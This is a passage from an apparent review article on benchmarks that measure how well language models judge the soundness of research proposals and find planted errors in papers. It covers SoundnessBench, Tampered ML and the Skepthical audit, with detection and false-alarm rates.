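The strict prompt shifted the criterion substantially but did not improve sensitivity, which appeared to fall. Part of that fall may come from averaging, since two of the models rejected almost everything.

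A sensitivity of 0.75 is low. Under the same assumptions, a judge with this sensitivity who was shown one sound and one weak proposal would pick the sound one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Judging by these figures, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 seem about equally able to tell sound proposals from weak ones. Ho and colleagues rank models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores with "sound" and with "weak" as the positive answer. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 69.7% and Claude 60.5%, but Claude separated the two groups at least as well and scored lower because it was so lenient. With the strict prompt, Claude's criterion was near the middle and its macro F1 rose to 68.6%.

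Kimi-Linear shows no such ability, since it passed slightly more of the weak proposals than of the sound ones under both prompts.

Ho and colleagues ran six sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 to 122 billion parameters, and concluded that larger models become more permissive toward weak work. Separating the two properties shows that the 35-billion model was both more lenient than the smallest model and much better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Between those two sizes, the false-positive rate rose from 69.0% to 80.8%, but the share of sound proposals recognised rose more, from 71.8% to 92.8%, which takes *d*′ from 0.08 to 0.59.

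### Screening 100 proposals

Suppose a group's agents produce 100 proposals, of which 20 are sound. Without a screener, the group would run all 100, which means four unsound experiments for every sound one. At the measured rates, each screener would pass the following numbers of proposals.

| Screener | Sound passed (of 20) | Weak passed (of 80) | Sound share of those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, standard prompt | 18 | 59 | 24% |
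| Average model, strict prompt | 7 | 16 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 15 | 28 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict prompt | 13 | 22 | 37% |

With the standard prompt and the average model, the group avoids 21 weak experiments and loses about two sound ones. That could be worthwhile if experiments are expensive, but three quarters of the experiments the group then runs are still weak. With the strict prompt, the group avoids 64 weak experiments but loses 13 of the 20 sound ones. Which prompt is better depends on the cost of an experiment and the value of a sound idea. Even with Claude, whose selection has the highest share of sound experiments in the table, the group would run more weak experiments than sound ones.

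A lenient judge does far less harm on SoundnessBench, where 58% of proposals are sound, than it would when screening ideas from a generator that produces few sound ones.

### Memory, length and literature search

Contamination is unlikely to explain the high false-positive rate. ICLR papers and reviews are public, so the models may have seen them in training, but a model that remembered the reviews should have found it easier to reject the weak proposals. Ho and colleagues also tested the ICLR 2026 proposals using only models whose training data ended before those papers came out. These models passed 77.5% of the weak proposals, compared with 73.9% across all years. Masking the names of methods changed the average rates by only about one percentage point.

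Ho and colleagues also tried programs that ignored a proposal's content and measured only one surface feature. A cut-off on length alone passed 63.3% of the sound proposals and 41.5% of the weak ones. They point out that this program rejects too many sound proposals, the opposite of the models' mistake, and take this as evidence that surface features don't explain the models' optimism. That is reasonable as far as the threshold goes, but the program's *d*′ is 0.55, not far below the average model's 0.75 and slightly above its 0.49 under the strict prompt. In the example of 100 proposals, the program would pass 13 sound and 33 weak ones, a higher proportion of sound ones than the average model passes under the standard prompt. The program has a small advantage because the team set its cut-off using the labels, but a model that is meant to understand the experiments should still easily do better.

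Searching the literature didn't help much either. The team tested ScholarEval, an agent that looks up earlier work on each method in a proposal and scores the method from 0 to 10. They compared it with the two prompts on 350 proposals for which it found relevant literature. With a cut-off of 8, it passed 73.3% of the sound proposals and 66.0% of the weak ones. Its macro F1 was 53.6%, against 47.5% for the standard prompt and 44.8% for the strict one, which Ho and colleagues call a modest improvement. But its sensitivity was only 0.21, against 0.56 for the standard prompt and 0.66 for the strict one, which suggests that it separated sound from weak proposals less well and that its macro F1 was higher because its cut-off was more balanced. Only 103 of these proposals were weak, so the estimates are rough.

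### Flaws that models notice and then forgive

To check that the models were reading the proposals, Ho and colleagues damaged 100 sound ones by swapping in datasets and metrics from an unrelated field. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and 1% of the damaged versions. It can detect a gross mismatch, so the faults it misses must be subtler.

One such proposal was for MUTUD, a method for training a speech system on sound and video and then running it on only one of them. The hypothesis is that this will take less computation than running a system that uses both, but none of the listed metrics measures computation. GPT-5.4 called this omission important but still rated the proposal high. Claude Opus 4.6 also noted the omission, but suggested that the measurements might be "implicitly covered".

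The area chair's summary for MUTUD gives other reasons for doubt, including unfair comparisons and a lack of novelty. The proposal names the baselines but gives little detail on how they were trained, so the models may not have had enough information to tell that the comparisons were unfair. Novelty should not count toward soundness, although it may have influenced the reviewers.

The models' error on FreeLM was more avoidable, because the flaw could be inferred from the proposal. FreeLM is a small language model that supposedly needs no further training for particular tasks. Reviewers objected that its training included data from the tasks used to test it, which made the comparison with GPT-3 unfair. One experiment in the proposal removes four named datasets from the training mixture to see how the model does on unseen tasks. This implies that the mixture normally contains them, and two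 of the four are also in the main test. Gemini 3.1 Pro praised the experiment's rigour but did not identify the problem it implied for the main comparison. GPT-5.4 mentioned possible contamination but still passed the proposal.

Ho and colleagues suggest that models give too much weight to familiar benchmarks, baselines and ablation studies, and too little to faults they have already found. Their few examples can't establish this, but *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports something similar in how models weigh evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a forecasting model's very high accuracy could reflect overfitting, then relied on that model most and cited the same accuracy as a reason. Models emphatically rejected such statistics when asked to review them in isolation.

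### Are the models too lenient, or are the labels too harsh?

With the experts' labels, the average false-positive rate under the standard prompt falls from 74.0% to 64.8%. Most of this drop must come from the choice of proposals rather than from errors in the reviewers' scores. On the 191 proposals that are weak under both sets of labels, the average rate was 63.3%. Even if every model had passed all 17 proposals that are weak only under the reviewers' labels, the rate with those labels would have been 66% on this sample. The 327 proposals in the sample were apparently easier to judge than the rest of the benchmark.

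A rough correction for bad labels supports the same conclusion. If 8% of the weak labels in the whole benchmark are wrong, as the experts' verdicts suggest, and models pass the mislabeled proposals as often as other sound ones, the false-positive rate on the truly weak proposals would be about 72%.

Label errors also don't explain the strict prompt's results. The experts rejected 50 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had called sound, so a strict model might have been right to reject many of these proposals. But under the strict prompt, the models recognised only 33.0% of the 69 proposals that both the reviewers and the experts judged sound, and GPT-5.4 recognised none.

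The labels may matter more for sensitivity. On the 260 proposals where the keys agree, the average rates under the standard prompt give a *d*′ of 1.07, compared with 0.75 on the full benchmark. Part of that increase could again come from an easier sample. But random errors in a key lower any judge's measured *d*′, so the models are probably somewhat better at this task than the main results suggest.

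The wording of the prompts accounts for some of the leniency and perhaps most of the strictness. The standard prompt defines "low" partly by trivial hypotheses and fundamental flaws, and a plan that reviewers scored 2 out of 4 may have neither. The strict prompt includes an instruction to prefer "low" when information is incomplete. The proposals are summaries that often omit details such as the number of repeated runs, so a model that follows this instruction literally could reject nearly all of them.

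Even so, the same standard prompt produced false-positive rates from 35.4% to 98.0%, so models differ greatly in leniency. They also differ when they review full papers. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.3-70B rated ICLR papers from two years 1.5 and 1.8 points higher than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 rated them about half a point lower. Models also tend to be too agreeable when they judge work that is easier to check than a research proposal. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models assessed feedback on incorrect programs written by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, close to the SoundnessBench averages of 91.8% for sound proposals and 26.0% for unsound ones.

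The optimism therefore seems to come mostly from the models themselves, at least those released up to early 2026. The later training that makes a model a helpful assistant does not seem to cause it. Ho and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B had a false-positive rate of 81.0% before that training and 80.8% after it.

A developer could reduce the leniency by adjusting the threshold on a small set of proposals with trusted labels, but that would not make the model better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. Testing that ability directly requires a format without a threshold, such as a choice between two proposals. *LigBench* (2026) uses this format for research ideas, with reviewer scores adjusted for bias, and reports that a model's choices on soundness agreed substantially with those of experts. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on reviewers' scores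 by pairing a published experiment with a copy that contains a deliberate flaw.

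## Telling a sound experiment from an altered copy: Tampered ML

Tampered ML consists of 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is a copy with an edit, typically to about 2% of the text, that introduces one methodological flaw. A model reads both, along with the hypothesis they test, and picks the sounder design. Ebadian and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2026 because they hope to automate parts of AI alignment research, where it is often hard to check whether a model's work is right.

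A model's leniency can affect its score on SoundnessBench but not on Tampered ML. However, the Tampered ML answer key is right only if the edit made the experiment worse, which is not always clear.

### From a conference talk to a flawed copy

The experiments come from 981 papers presented at NeurIPS (512), ICLR (324) and ICML (145) between 2024 and 2026. The papers are "orals", the few a conference selects for talks, but those from NeurIPS 2025 also include "spotlights", the next tier down. About 70% are from 2025.

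Language models did most of the work of building Tampered ML. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each of six criteria, including whether it had a testable hypothesis and at least two concrete experiments, and the team kept papers that scored at least 8 out of 12. Another criterion was whether the experiments could be described without revealing which paper they came from, since a model that recognises the paper might pick the original from memory.

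Claude Opus 4.6 then extracted an experiment from the paper and rewrote it as a proposal. Further model calls compared the extraction with the paper and the proposal with the extraction, and checked that the proposal made sense alone. Next, Opus 4.6 planned a flaw and edited it into a copy. Each copy had to pass four checks, or gates:

1. The edited detail must differ from everything the paper did, including its variants and ablations.
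2. The edit must change the experiment that someone would run, so that no single implementation fits both descriptions.
3. A reader must be able to detect the flaw without the paper.
4. The copy must not contain odd wording or stray comments that give it away.

In the hypothetical study of repeated pages, changing "delete near-copies" to "remove pages that closely repeat others" would fail the second gate, but changing the baseline from random deletion to the full dataset would pass.

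The team also removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. The scores therefore understate how well models would do on ordinary flaws, many of which are presumably easier to spot than those that remain.

### The kinds of flaw

Ebadian and colleagues sort the flaws into eight kinds. An early trial set of 59 altered experiments used ten labels. To show the range of flaws, this table applies each of the ten labels to the study of repeated pages.

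| Label | How the flaw could enter the study |
|---|---|
| Confound | The filtered dataset is smaller, and no comparison accounts for its size. |
| Data leakage | The team sets the filter's cut-off using the test questions on which it will report results. |
| Selection bias | The test includes only questions that the model got wrong before filtering. |
| Construct validity | The team counts answers that contain a number and calls this arithmetic ability. |
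| Metric mismatch | The claim is about arithmetic, but the team reports a general language score. |
| Strawman null | The older filter used for comparison runs at settings that make it fail. |
| Circular reasoning | The team defines harmful copies as those whose removal improves arithmetic, then reports that removing them improves arithmetic. |
| Statistical misuse | The team trains each model once and treats the test questions as repeated training runs. |
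| Aggregation bias | An average over all questions hides a loss on division. |
| Robustness theatre | The team checks its result with changes too small to affect any model. |

Confounds and data leakage made up 38 of the 59 trial items. A proposal with either flaw can still look thorough, with all the expected datasets, baselines and metrics.

### Two pairs, step by step

The team gave its human validators a practice pair that contains a case of data leakage. The experiment involves choosing hyperparameters, settings such as how fast a model learns. A sound design tries several settings on one set of examples and then measures the chosen one on a separate test set. Design B tunes the settings on the test set.

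Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test has 1,000 questions. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 82.4% on average, which is 2.4 points too high. Because all the settings are tested on the same questions, their errors are correlated and the gap would be smaller, but the reported score would still be too high.

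One design in the practice pair also contains a distractor, the phrase "Following established best practices", which sounds rigorous but changes nothing. A validator has to ignore it and notice where the tuning happens.

In one pair from the early trial, the flaw looks like a precaution. The paper compares two kinds of image classifier. One detects concepts in the image, then uses a small formula to turn them into a label. The other predicts the label directly from the image. The altered copy limits the direct classifier to the same number of parameters as the small formula, "to ensure fair comparison".

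That restriction is unfair because the formula does only the last step. If the detectors output 10 concepts, a formula for a yes-or-no label needs about 10 weights. A direct classifier that receives 512 numbers describing the image needs at least 512 weights to use them all, so the restriction would handicap it and the concept-based method would win.

### Right in one order and right in both

Each model judges every pair twice, once with the original first and once with the altered copy first. Per-order accuracy is the average of the model's accuracies in the two orders. Both-orders accuracy is the share of pairs that the model gets right both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

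Other strategies that ignore whether a design is sound get different scores. A model that always picks the first design has a per-order accuracy of 50% and a both-orders accuracy of zero. A model that always picks the design with more commas might score 50% on both measures, because its choice doesn't depend on the order. A both-orders accuracy above 25% is therefore only weak evidence that a consistent judge can recognize a sound design.

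Ebadian and colleagues tested 22 models. Claude Opus 5 got 77.9% of the pairs right in both orders, and Claude Fable 5 scored within about a point of that. Fable 5 refused to judge some pairs, so which of the two scored higher may depend on whether refusals count as errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 averaged 69%, based on the published counts of how many pairs were solved by one, two or all three of them.

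Opus 4.6 scored only 43%, mainly because its answers changed with the order in which each pair was shown. It was right in exactly one order on 871 pairs (47%) and wrong in both on about 10%, so its average accuracy across the two orders was about 66%. If it favoured the same position in all 871 of those pairs, it recognised the original about 90% of the time in that position and 43% of the time in the other. A laboratory that always put the original in the same position could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the model's ability.

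The next table shows how often some of the models were right in only one order. Its last column gives the share of those correct answers in which the model also explained the planted flaw correctly.

| Model | Right in exactly one order | Explained the planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.1% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.8% | 92.0% |
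| Opus 4.7 | 23.4% | 92.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 28.6% | 73.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 32.6% | 87.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 46.9% | 92.0% |

These order effects are surprisingly large for 2026. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of five LLM judges from that year on general judging tasks. The effects may be larger here because the two designs are so similar. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that position matters most when two candidates are close in quality. A model that doesn't recognize how serious a one-sentence change is will judge the two designs to be close in quality.

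Similarity alone doesn't make order affect a judge's choice, though. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges that saw two identical texts always called a tie, and order affected their choices only when one text displayed something like a citation. Order may matter most when a judge has noticed a difference but is unsure how to evaluate it. Tampered ML's prompt doesn't allow a tie, so an unsure model has to choose one of the two.

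The direction of the bias also varies. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It favoured the second text in 794 of them and the first in one. A fixed correction for one position would be unsafe, but asking for the comparison in both orders works for any model. Training can also help. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) trained a model on comparisons between papers and greatly reduced its position bias.

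### Lucky answers or real detection?

A model that favours the first design will sometimes pick the original just because it came first. To find out how often this happened, Ebadian and colleagues took the 8,781 cases in which one of 19 models was right in only one of the two orders. They gave Opus 4.7 the model's reasoning from the correct answer and a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning counted as an exact match only if it named the same detail, the same change and the same reason the change does harm.

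It matched exactly in 85.5% of cases. In another 14.4%, the model criticised the right detail for a different reason, and in 0.1% it found no flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 rechecked 80 of the exact matches; Gemini agreed with 99% of them and GPT-5.2 with 91%.

The near absence of complete misses is weak evidence, because the designs are nearly identical and anyone who compares them will notice the edited detail. The exact matches are better evidence, since they require the right causal explanation, but they don't prove that the explanation determined the choice. A model biased towards the first design would justify its choice by faulting the second, and the planted flaw is the obvious fault to cite. The same model chose the flawed design when the order changed, so it could give the right explanation in one order without applying it in the other.

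### Detail, convention and a plausible excuse

When models chose the altered design, they often named the relevant problem and then dismissed it. Ebadian and colleagues describe seven kinds of failure. In three of them, the model relies on a poor substitute for soundness:

- It treats common practice in the field as proof that a method is valid.
- It repeats the altered proposal's own justification, as if a stated reason were evidence.
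- It takes extra detail or openness for rigour, even when the detail describes the flaw.

Three other errors are failures of reasoning. A model may criticise both designs without working out which fault is decisive, contradict what it argued when the designs were shown in the other order, or apply a sound principle to the wrong case. In the last kind of error, the model relies on what it remembers, or thinks it remembers, of the original paper and neglects the proposal it was given.

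A stated reason can mislead reviewers who want to know why a study did something. In the image classifier pair, "to ensure fair comparison" introduces the restriction that makes the comparison unfair. All four models in the trial handled that pair correctly, so the phrase doesn't always mislead them.

Results from the trial also suggest that noticing flaws is the easier part. Eight models each read only the altered versions of the 59 experiments and listed the faults in each by severity. Sonnet 4.6 judged that the faults they called critical or notable included the planted flaw in 86% to 97% of cases. But a long list has a good chance of including any given flaw, and the result doesn't show how many serious faults the models would have alleged in the originals.

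Ebadian and colleagues tested the same idea by giving models more help on 896 hard pairs that at least one of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed. Telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini that one design contained a deliberate flaw raised their both-orders accuracy, and naming the kind of flaw raised it further. Separate reviews of each design, with the criticisms sorted by severity, also helped, especially for Opus 4.7. Some of the improvement could come from a second attempt at pairs selected for failure, but that wouldn't explain why naming the kind of flaw helped more than saying only that there was one.

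Outside a benchmark, nobody can tell the model which kind of flaw to look for. The separate reviews are more practical because a laboratory could produce them for any two proposals. More reasoning helped every model too, with diminishing returns, but it couldn't make up for a weaker model. Opus 5 at its lowest effort setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

### Scoring one proposal at a time

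Someone reviewing a real proposal rarely has an almost identical copy to compare it with, which would show which sentence to doubt. Ebadian and colleagues therefore had models score each proposal separately for soundness, from 0 to 100, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. They averaged three scores per proposal and counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average, with half a point for a tie, so guessing would score about 50%.

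When models scored the two versions separately, every one did worse than its per-order accuracy in direct comparison, by 4 to 19 points. Opus 5 fell to 68.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 67.6%. Opus 4.6 had the smallest drop, which makes sense because separate scoring removes the order effect that had hurt it. A model's success on a pair in one format correlated only weakly with its success on that pair in the other (0.17 to 0.26). Direct comparison may mostly test whether a model can assess a difference once it has been located, while separate scoring may mostly test whether it can find the problem at all.

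Opus 5's score of 68.8% shows only that it usually rated the original above the altered copy, not that it would correctly approve or reject 69% of proposals. Both versions could score above 80, and a screener with a cut-off of 70 would then approve the flawed one too.

### What a perfect judge would score

Human validators checked 210 pairs, of which 128 are in the final benchmark. Nine experts, all late-stage PhD students or PhD graduates, checked 110 pairs, and 83 people with graduate coursework in machine learning checked the other 100. Each pair had one validator, who first chose a design without knowing which was the original. The validator then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and consequential.

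The validators called 166 pairs valid, 27 ambiguous and 17 invalid. The sample deliberately contained many pairs that strong models had failed, so the team weighted the results to match the benchmark. They estimated that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%. In most of the rejected pairs, the edit changed the method, but the validator thought the new method was a reasonable alternative or that its harm depended on unstated assumptions.

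A perfect judge would pick the original in all the valid pairs, which gives it 86%. Its score on the other 14% depends on what is wrong with them. If the altered design is better in all of them, the judge's total stays at 86%. If the two designs are equally good and the judge picks at random each time, it gets a quarter of these pairs right in both orders, for a total of about 90%. If it instead picks the same design in both orders, it gets half of them right, for a total of 93%. Opus 5's score of 77.9% is therefore roughly 8 to 15 points below the practical maximum.

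Bad pairs explain only a small part of the models' errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 average 69% both-orders accuracy on all pairs. The validation results suggest they would average about 74% on the valid pairs alone, if the pairs checked are representative. All three models failed 290 pairs, and about 190 of those probably contain a real flaw.

The 86% may be too high. Validators chose the altered design 73 times, and in 46 of those cases (63%) they then judged the flaw valid. Some surely recognised a subtle mistake once they read the explanation, but others may have deferred to it. Each pair had only one validator, so it is impossible to tell which validators did which.

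### People and models

There is no human accuracy figure for the benchmark. In their first, blind choice, the validators picked the original in 123 of the 210 pairs (59%), picked the altered copy in 73 and called 14 unclear. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating these results as human performance, because the sample was unusually hard and the choice served mainly to get validators to read both designs.

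Weighting the blind choices to match the benchmark addresses the first objection and raises the validators' figure to about 62%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 averaged about 78% per-order accuracy. The validators had the advantage of seeing the differences highlighted, but they could answer "unclear" and may have put little effort into a preliminary question. The comparison is too loose to show that models are better than people at telling a sound experiment from an altered copy, but there is no evidence that they are worse.

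Models perform differently when they have to judge which of two proposals is more worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which experienced researchers had a strong preference. Joren and Benton also worked on Tampered ML. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher, and Opus 5 was near chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so even Fable 5's result may be chance. The proposals in TASTE also differ in many ways, and there is no highlighted sentence or planted flaw to show which is better.

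## Finding planted errors in papers: tests of AI reviewers

A submitted paper is much longer than the proposals in Tampered ML, has no second version for comparison, and may contain no serious error. To test AI reviewers under these conditions, researchers insert an error into a real paper and check whether the review mentions it. This gives them a definite answer to score against, which AAAR-1.0's weakness task lacked because it relied on human reviewers' comments.

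### Early benchmarks of planted errors

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, had GPT-4o weaken 500 language processing papers, for example by deleting an ablation study or substituting an unsuitable dataset. Human experts decided which changes suited each paper and checked the results. The part of their benchmark, LimitGen, that uses these planted faults has 1,000 examples covering 11 kinds of fault. The prompt specifies which of four aspects of the paper to examine, such as experimental design, and the model lists three limitations. It succeeds if at least one of them matches the kind of fault that was planted. GPT-4o succeeded on 52.0% of the examples and people on 86.0%. A team of agents built on the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 68.1%, or 77.9% when it could also read related papers.

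This scoring is generous because three of the four aspects have only two or three kinds of fault, so a model could match any of them with a stock list of complaints, without reading the paper. Xu and colleagues therefore also graded each answer from 0 to 5 on how closely it matched the planted fault. People averaged 3.52 and GPT-4o averaged 1.34. These scores better indicate how much an author would learn from each one's review.

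FLAWS, a benchmark by Xi, Rao and colleagues from late 2025, plants only technical errors and has models report what they find in a fixed format (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). This format tests whether a model can find an error when it is looking for one, but not whether it would mention the error in an ordinary review.

A benchmark from the AI company Sakana AI also measures how much an error matters. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) first had GPT-4.1 contradict randomly chosen sentences, but some were central claims and others minor details. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and counted the links between each statement and the nearest main claim. In the hypothetical study of repeated pages, "filtering improves arithmetic" would be at distance 0, the result that supports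 it at distance 1, and the settings used to get that result at distance 2. The team contradicted one statement at each distance, producing 1,164 altered versions of 257 conference papers.

The team's own reviewing system, built on Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), wrote four reviews of each paper. When a main claim had been contradicted, at least one review caught it in more than 70% of cases, about four times the rate of the best of three older systems. Contradictions further from the main claim were caught less often. Much of the lead came from the choice of model. One of the older systems improved considerably when the team gave it Claude and let it read the whole paper. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not fit coherently with the sentences around them.

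### The Skepthical audit

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues published *Auditing AI peer reviewers* in November 2026, together with Skepthical, their own AI reviewer. They planted errors at three levels of severity and used unaltered copies of the papers to measure false alarms. FLAWS had neither severity levels nor unaltered copies.

They used 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all newer than the training data of the models they tested. A language model planted four errors in each of three copies of every paper: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. One astrophysics paper had too few equations to alter, so the total was 357 errors instead of 360.

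| Type | A subtle error | A blatant error |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A figure taken from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5%. | An upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays becomes a lower limit. |
| Number | A ratio in the abstract changes from 0.34 to 0.35, but the body still has 0.34. | The abstract mentions 140 dwarf galaxies, but the study covers 14. |
| Mathematics | A sum starts at *n* = 0 instead of *n* = 1. | The formula *γ*² = 1/(1 − *v*²) becomes *γ*² = 1/√(1 − *v*²). |
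| General | "Effect" becomes "affect". | The abstract says that the cost of a method grows steeply, and the body says the opposite. |

A program checked that each edit changed the text in exactly one place and that the paper still compiled. It could not check whether the edit was an error, and some edits are doubtful. One edit labelled a subtle citation error deletes "Schechter-like" from a reference to "the Schechter-like parametric model" in another paper. The shorter sentence is vaguer but still true, so a reviewer who ignores it has not missed an error. The severity labels are also a poor guide to difficulty. The mathematical error labelled subtle in the table makes the first term of the sum a division by zero, which a careful reader could spot at once.

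The team tested twelve reviewing systems. Six were single calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each model was tested with both a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of detailed instructions. Two were versions of Claude Code, an agent that used Opus 4.7 and could run programs and download papers, one with the short prompt and one with the detailed prompt. Three were publicly available reviewing tools. The last was Skepthical, which combines models from three companies and has a separate module for each type of error. The detailed instructions came from Skepthical.

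Three LLM judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voted on whether each review had identified each planted error. They showed no tendency to favour reviews by their own company's models. For one astrophysics paper, a team member judged the same reviews without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the human rejected, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high. A human check of one paper is small for a benchmark in which models both wrote the errors and judged the reviews.

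### Which errors the reviewers found

The table shows the share of planted errors found. The first five columns of figures are for the machine-learning papers.

| Reviewer and prompt | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All | All, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 57.8% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 81.1% | 61.3% |
| Skepthical | 53.3% | 91.1% | 77.8% | 84.4% | 76.7% | 70.6% |
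| Claude Code, detailed | 60.0% | 86.7% | 71.1% | 75.6% | 73.3% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 57.8% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 68.9% | 72.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 28.9% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 68.9% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 26.7% | 57.8% | 62.2% | 57.8% | 51.1% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 13.3% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 66.7% | 43.9% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 15.6% | 42.2% | 24.4% | 55.6% | 34.4% | 28.8% |
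| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 0.0% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 28.9% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 0.0% | 4.4% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the team ran only on astrophysics, found 40.7% of the planted errors. With 15 papers per field, most totals are uncertain by 5 to 9 percentage points either way. GPT-5.5's lead over Skepthical on machine learning and other small differences in the table could therefore be due to chance.

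The two small open models found less than 3% of the errors. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, and human reviewers probably don't often list typos or numbers that disagree in the second decimal place. A model that imitates them well could therefore miss nearly all the errors in this test. This explanation doesn't apply to the PaperAudit-Bench detector, which was designed to find errors.

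The next table averages the results of the nine other systems on the machine-learning papers.

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find, and the AI reviewers missed even blatant ones about half the time. In astrophysics, average detection rates for these errors were lower, ranging from 8.7% for subtle errors to 24.3% for blatant ones. Clear general errors were harder to find than subtle ones because the subtle ones are mostly typos, while the clear ones include more important problems, such as results that don't match the methods.

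The prompt made a large difference, partly because the detailed instructions specify what to look for. Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a 471-word prompt that named the four types of error with brief examples. On machine learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 63.9% of the errors with the one-sentence prompt, 76.1% with the 471-word prompt and 81.1% with the full instructions, so most of the improvement came from a short list of things to check. That list matched the planted errors exactly, but nobody can write one that matches the unknown errors in a new paper. The same systems would therefore probably find a smaller share of errors in use than they did with the detailed prompts.

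### When tools helped

Access to tools did not help without instructions to use them. With the one-sentence prompt, Claude Code only read each astrophysics paper and replied, and it found fewer errors than a single call to the same model in both astrophysics and machine learning. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and beat the single call by 12.0 points on errors in numbers and 16.4 points on errors in mathematics. On the machine-learning papers, which have fewer equations to check, the difference between the two was not significant.

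Skepthical's citation module has to download and read the papers that an author cites. Claude Code could also download them, but it never did so in the astrophysics runs. Skepthical found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Its advantage disappeared in machine learning. Some of the errors there were easier, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, and the models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better, which would make looking up the sources less useful.

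Skepthical costs $2.41 and takes about 24 minutes per paper, while a single model with the detailed prompt costs $0.55 and takes two minutes on average. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt found 68.9% of the errors and Skepthical found 70.6%, but a far larger share of GPT-5.5's criticisms were false.

Different systems often found different errors. Skepthical and Claude Code agreed on citation and numerical errors in astrophysics papers no more often than chance would predict, given how many errors each found. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) had a similar result with 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Combining the systems' reviews would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak did not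 measure.

### False alarms on unaltered papers

Zubeldia and colleagues use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of a system's criticisms of unaltered papers that were clearly false. This is closer to one minus precision than to the usual false-positive rate.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
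| GPT-5.5 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 5.9% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code | 7.4% | 3.5% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | | 2.8% | | 4.0% |

The rate of false criticisms can rise even when their number falls. In machine learning, the detailed prompt reduced GPT-5.5's criticisms from 131 to 69 and its false ones from 12 to 9. The rate rose because the prompt cut the number of general criticisms, which are rarely false. Criticisms of the mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms.

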